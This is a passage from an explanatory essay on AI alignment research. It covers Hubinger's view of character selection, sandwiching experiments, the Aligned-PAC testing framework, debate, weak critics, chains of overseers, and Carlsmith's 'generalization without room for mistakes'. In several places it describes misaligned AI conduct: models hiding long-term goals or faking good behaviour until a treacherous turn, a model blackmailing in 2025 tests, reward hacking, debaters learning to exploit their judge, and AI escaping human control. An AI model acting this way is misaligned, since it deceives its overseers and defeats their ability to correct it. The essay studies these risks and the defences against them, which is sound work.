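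Developers have also given models more freedom. Kutasov and colleagues say that training on chats was enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but not once the models could use tools. A model that misbehaves more when given more freedom may have the same values as its predecessor but more chances to act on them.

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to give models of different strengths the same training in values, the same tools and the same tests. The old experiment with simulated traffic did this by changing only the size of the network. Commercial developers have little reason to run such a comparison, because they won't use last year's safety training in a new product when they have something better. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work as models grow.

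### Good behaviour now and harder problems later

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argued that developers had so far met only the easy versions of the alignment problem. People could still read what a model had done and judge it directly. The misaligned models developers had found were also easy to catch, because they wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning or mistook invented scenarios for real ones.

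The first part of this is already outdated, because mathematicians can't tell which of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts are right just by reading them. Hubinger did allow for outputs that are hard to review only because of their volume, though, and volume is part of the difficulty with the manuscripts.

He argues that greater capability might change a model's values by changing which character training selects. He says a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and reinforcement learning selects those that do well at the training tasks. A weak model may imitate a robot from a film passably, but it would imitate a real superintelligence badly and earn little reward. A stronger model can play the superintelligence better, so training may start to favour that character. The new character might be good or bad. If it is bad, it will probably be much better at hiding this than the blackmailing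 AI of the 2025 tests.

If this is right, methods that make a small model play a well-behaved assistant could select a different character in a larger one. The similar value maps in Liu and colleagues' models don't rule this out. Training on documents about good AI is a sensible response, since it makes good characters more prominent, but nobody has tested it on models that can play a convincing superintelligence.

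Hubinger is most concerned about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward gathering money and influence, and succeeding at them requires pursuing consistent goals for months. A model with its own long-term goals might behave well in training only to protect those goals, as in the treacherous turn, and training that judges only results would no longer correct them. Early in 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25 per cent, compared with 10–15 per cent for the selection of bad characters and 5–10 per cent for problems from pretraining alone. He has since cut the figure for pretraining to 1–5 per cent, because larger pretrained models have continued to behave as predictors without goals of their own.

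A commenter on Hubinger's post argues that a model that spends computation on hiding its goal has less left for the task, so training should gradually redirect that computation to the task. This reverses the argument about calculus problems, which held that training would remove concern for other people because it slightly reduced performance. It has the same weakness, because a capable model might need very little effort to behave well while it waits. When Hubinger wrote, developers had done too little training on such long tasks for either side to cite results.

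## Can the generalisation be tested, or the need for it reduced?

Before the software company hands over its payroll system, it wants to know whether its model learned the intended rule. Testing the model on payroll systems requires an answer key, and if the reviewer could write one, she could supervise that work directly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that tasks needing scalable oversight are by definition hard for people to evaluate, so people also struggle to verify that the oversight worked. It also asks what an overseer should do when a model trained this way appears to misbehave. If the model refuses to produce a report that the reviewer considers harmless, it may have learned a bad rule, or it may have noticed that the report covers only one accountant.

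### Keeping the experts out until the end

Researchers can work around the missing answer key by choosing a task that experts can mark and keeping the experts out until the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed such experiments in 2021 and called them sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a research procedure:

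1. Non-experts, who understand the task but can't do or judge it reliably, try to get good work out of the model. They may use any method that doesn't draw on the experts or on anything the experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. The experts mark the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision.
4. The researchers improve the method and start again.

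For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound advice from a model that has read both medical research and a lot of nonsense. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on their first attempt, because if a model surpassed every expert, nobody could grade its answers.

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with a model, and existing answer keys replaced experts. In one task they answered specialised exam questions, and in the other they had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. With the model's help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each. The researchers left out a fifth person on each task who beat the model unaided, which makes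 sense because that person wasn't a weak supervisor.

However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that a team can do this well without anyone judging the model's arguments. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she gets about 48 right alone. The model gets 60 per cent right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers the 30 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, the team scores 30 + 42 = 72. That is 12 points more than the model scores alone, even though she hasn't caught any of its mistakes on the questions she couldn't answer.

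Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to a job much like the software company's. A model has to write the requirements document for a website wanted by a user who can't program. Their system splits the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The score is the share of the intended website's requirements that the document satisfies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, the score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554, a gain of 54 per cent. But the same model had scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, so the gain over no conversation was about 19 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose only from 0.565 to 0.618.

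Language models played both the users and the markers in the main experiments. One real non-expert also tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the user answered more questions. The simulated users knew all the requirements from the start, so the experiment measures how well questions draw out what a user already wants. The reviewer, by contrast, had difficulty with the accountant's average because she had never thought about group size.

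A sandwiching experiment tests a method on tasks that experts can mark, so even a very successful one leaves open whether the method will generalise to the tasks the company needs it for, which experts can't mark.

### Drawing requirements at random

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a test with a mathematical guarantee. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new examples of the same kind. The extension deals with when success on some of a supervisor's requirements carries over to requirements not used in training.

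The supervisor can describe what she wants through many specific requirements instead of one score. Each requirement has a loss, a distribution and a threshold. The loss measures how badly the model did on one example, from 0 to 1. The distribution is the range of examples the requirement applies to, and the threshold is the highest average loss she will accept. For example, a privacy requirement might set the loss at 1 if a reader can work out somebody's pay and 0 otherwise, apply to requests about groups of fewer than five people, and have a threshold of 0.01. A model gains nothing by doing better than a threshold, so it can't make up for disclosing salaries by producing very tidy invoices.

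The company then needs a way to draw requirements at random from the whole collection, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call T. They measure how badly a model breaks a requirement, and how far its training record overstates its success:

violation = (average loss − threshold)² if the loss is over the threshold, otherwise 0

misalignment gap = average violation across T − average violation across the training requirements

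If the average violation is 0.01 on the training requirements and 0.15 across T, the gap is 0.14. A small gap is good only if the model also does well on its training requirements, because a model that violates old and new requirements equally has no gap.

Their first theorem gives the size of a test that estimates the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

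The company draws N new requirements from T and makes N random picks from the training requirements. It tries the model on k new examples of each, which makes 2Nk examples altogether. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 80 is about 4.382, N is 3,506 and k is 10, so the company needs 70,120 examples.

The proof adds two sources of error. At the stated confidence, chance variation in which 3,506 requirements the company draws contributes at most 0.025. Using only ten examples of each requirement contributes at most another 0.025, because a requirement that the model just meets will sometimes look broken by chance. The total error is therefore at most 0.05 for each of the two averages and 0.1 for the gap between them.

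This test is large, and its answer is fairly coarse. If the reviewer took five minutes to mark each example, she would need more than three years of full-time work. With an error of 0.1, the test could also miss that a model completely fails one new requirement in ten. Halving the error to 0.05 would take 14,023 new requirements and 560,920 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number of new requirements any method needs grows with 1/ε², so a cleverer estimate can't avoid most of this work.

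If the company only wants a pass or fail, it needs much less data. Suppose it draws 60 requirements, tries 35 examples of each (2,100 in total) and accepts the model only if it passes all 60. By another of their theorems, a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. To get the same guarantee for a model that fails this badly on more than one requirement in a thousand, the company would need 5,992 requirements and 209,720 examples.

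### Requirements that nobody listed

These guarantees cover only requirements drawn from T and only the model the company tested. If the model fails and the company retrains it, the company has to draw new requirements, because the retrained model may have learned to meet the old ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many training requirements a model needs before success on them carries over to new ones. Their theorems measure the gap after training but don't show how to make it small.

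The examples still need correct marks. If the reviewer believes that averages never reveal anyone's pay, she will give the accountant's report a loss of 0. A larger sample would then give a more precise estimate of how well the model satisfies her mistaken belief. The company can avoid some of these errors by writing requirements that a program can check. For instance, the program could try to reconstruct each salary from the published report and the staff list. The reviewer then defines the harm once instead of having to recognise it in thousands of reports.

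A more capable model can do things that T doesn't cover, and no sample from T can reveal this. Suppose the company's requirements cover lists and averages thoroughly, and the model passes. A stronger version then publishes a formula that predicts salaries. Nobody wrote a requirement about formulas, so the sample could not have included one. The test's estimate is still accurate for T, but it doesn't account for the new behaviour.

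Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and use the failures of earlier models to look for missing ones. This would help produce more requirements, and a capable agent might well think of the formula. But they warn that the agent may miss the same things as the model under test, and that thousands of near-duplicate requirements can still leave out something important.

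### Giving the supervisor better help

Since a test can't cover everything, the company might try to rely less on generalisation. Scalable oversight does this by helping the supervisor judge more of the work herself. In debate, one of the best-known methods, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. If one model defended the accountant's report, its opponent would have a good reason to mention that Leeds has only one accountant.

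*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps non-experts judge claims about unfamiliar scientific or technical subjects. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, though random guessing would score 50 per cent. Hearing from a single model that argued for one answer brought no improvement.

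The researchers also checked whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although this drop could also be chance.

How the advisers help the judge also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, the weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. Training debaters to win also gives them a reason to learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which such training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters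 to exploit their judge, and another in which debate training reduced reward hacking.

### Weak critics

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to say what should be checked again. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could suggest checking a boundary case or point out a missing condition without having the solution.

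The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. With 16 attempts, a question counts as correct if any attempt was right.

| Test | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, no critic | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
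| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The columns for one attempt are more relevant to a weak supervisor, because she can't reliably pick the right answer out of 16. With one attempt, the critic helped a lot with instructions but added only 1.5 points in science and two more correct answers out of 60 in mathematics. Still, the mathematics critic scored only 40 per cent by itself, so a model can usefully advise one that is far better at the task.

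Some of the improvement may come simply from having a second try. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, but they did try reusing critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. On the instructions test with 16 attempts, even these misleading critiques raised the score from 77.8 per cent with no critic to 88.0 per cent. On the science test with four attempts, they lowered it from 74.8 to 68.2 per cent.

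Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to give, without a critique, the answers they would have given with a good one. The average score on instructions rose from 61.6 to a peak of 68.7 per cent. In science, a smaller model improved from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent but had fallen back to 39.3 by the last round of training. The researchers kept critiques that another check rated as useful and that led to a correct revised answer. The training therefore still needed an answer key. The software company has one for patches but not for payroll systems.

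With values, the result would also depend on what the model does with the advice. If the reviewer asks a good question, such as "Could anyone work out a colleague's pay from this?", a model that has learned the intended rule can use everything it knows about statistics to answer her and fix the report. One that has learned the copying rule might just add a reassuring paragraph about anonymity and leave the problem in place.

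### A chain of smaller steps

The company could also avoid asking one person to supervise a vastly stronger model. The reviewer might train a slightly stronger model and check it carefully, then use it to supervise the next one, and so on. In OpenAI's experiments, this bootstrapping helped in chess but not with human preferences. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* presents an optimistic argument that developers can add whatever one generation lacked to the training data or the written specification before training the next. This could fail if AI systems began improving themselves without people involved.

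Small losses add up over a long chain. Suppose each model handles as intended 98 per cent of the cases that the model before it handled as intended. If the losses are independent, the share that survives 20 steps is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about 67 per cent. To keep 90 per cent, each step would have to preserve about 99.5 per cent. The result also depends on where the losses fall. If every model has trouble with the same 2 per cent of cases, 98 per cent survive however long the chain is. If each step loses a different 2 per cent of the original cases, only 60 per cent survive.

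Shorter steps therefore help only if each is accurate enough to make up for there being more of them. Five larger steps that each preserved 95 per cent would keep about 77 per cent overall, compared with about 67 per cent for 20 steps at 98 per cent.

Later models might also repair some of the damage. Suppose each step loses 2 per cent of the cases still handled as intended but recovers a tenth of those already lost:

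next share = 0.98 × current share + 0.1 × (1 − current share)

After 20 steps, about 85 per cent of the cases survive instead of 67, and the share eventually settles at about 83 per cent.

For this to happen, the company needs a record of what it wanted that isn't passed from model to model. If each model learns only from the verdicts of the one before it, there is no way to tell whether a concern for small groups was lost or never existed. But the company can keep the reviewer's original judgements and her reason for them, which was that employees shouldn't be able to find out what their colleagues earn. A later model could then work out that giving an average for a single accountant defeats that purpose, even if every earlier model had missed it. A more capable model can make this kind of repair more easily, provided it is still trying to serve the purpose.

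*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how hard each stage might be when the stronger system works against its overseer. It models oversight as a contest and measures ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to take about 91 per cent of the points. For chains of overseers facing a 400-point gap in general ability, the paper estimates that oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fall further for stronger systems. All four rates are far below the 98 per cent in the example, though they are estimates from simplified games, and a cooperative model would be much easier to oversee.

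### From safe tests to dangerous situations

All these methods let developers learn from mistakes while mistakes do little harm. The central difficulty in Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* is that the AI's good behaviour must then carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones without a trial run, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". An input counts as dangerous if it gives the AI a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control. Developers can't safely test whether the AI would turn such an opportunity down, because they would have to offer it.

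The problem isn't hopeless. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. He divides the task for AI developers into four steps: getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, making sure it isn't faking this, ensuring that it also does so on dangerous inputs, and giving it instructions that rule out catastrophe.

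Even at the start, a weak supervisor may reward bad behaviour that she can't recognise. Carlsmith thinks developers can survive some of these mistakes, since a model that learned to cheat on its tasks wouldn't necessarily try to seize power. He worries more about faking, because a model that can tell when someone is checking may pass every test that is safe to run.

If the AI isn't faking good behaviour, developers can test it on kinds of situations they left out of its training. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned not to press a button that would give it more computing power. To predict whether it will still leave the button alone when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, its developers can leave fans of several other teams out of training and see how it behaves with them. The software company could similarly leave out every requirement about medical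 records, then test whether the model protects those records anyway.

Rehearsals work for football fans because one team's fans are much like another's. But the move to dangerous inputs may differ from every change developers can safely try, since having real power might affect how an AI behaves. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs become more capable. For instance, an AI that was good enough at manipulation could be dangerous just to talk to.

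Carlsmith therefore recommends that developers avoid making an AI more capable and giving it dangerous options at the same time. The company could upgrade its model while the model can reach only a copy of the payroll database with invented salaries, test it there, and later give the same version access to the real database. He also thinks no single model has to remain safe all the way to superintelligence, because each generation can help people secure the next. But every generation still has to move from safe inputs to dangerous ones. He suspects some uncertainty about that move may be impossible to remove, as it would be if people tried to enhance a human's intelligence.
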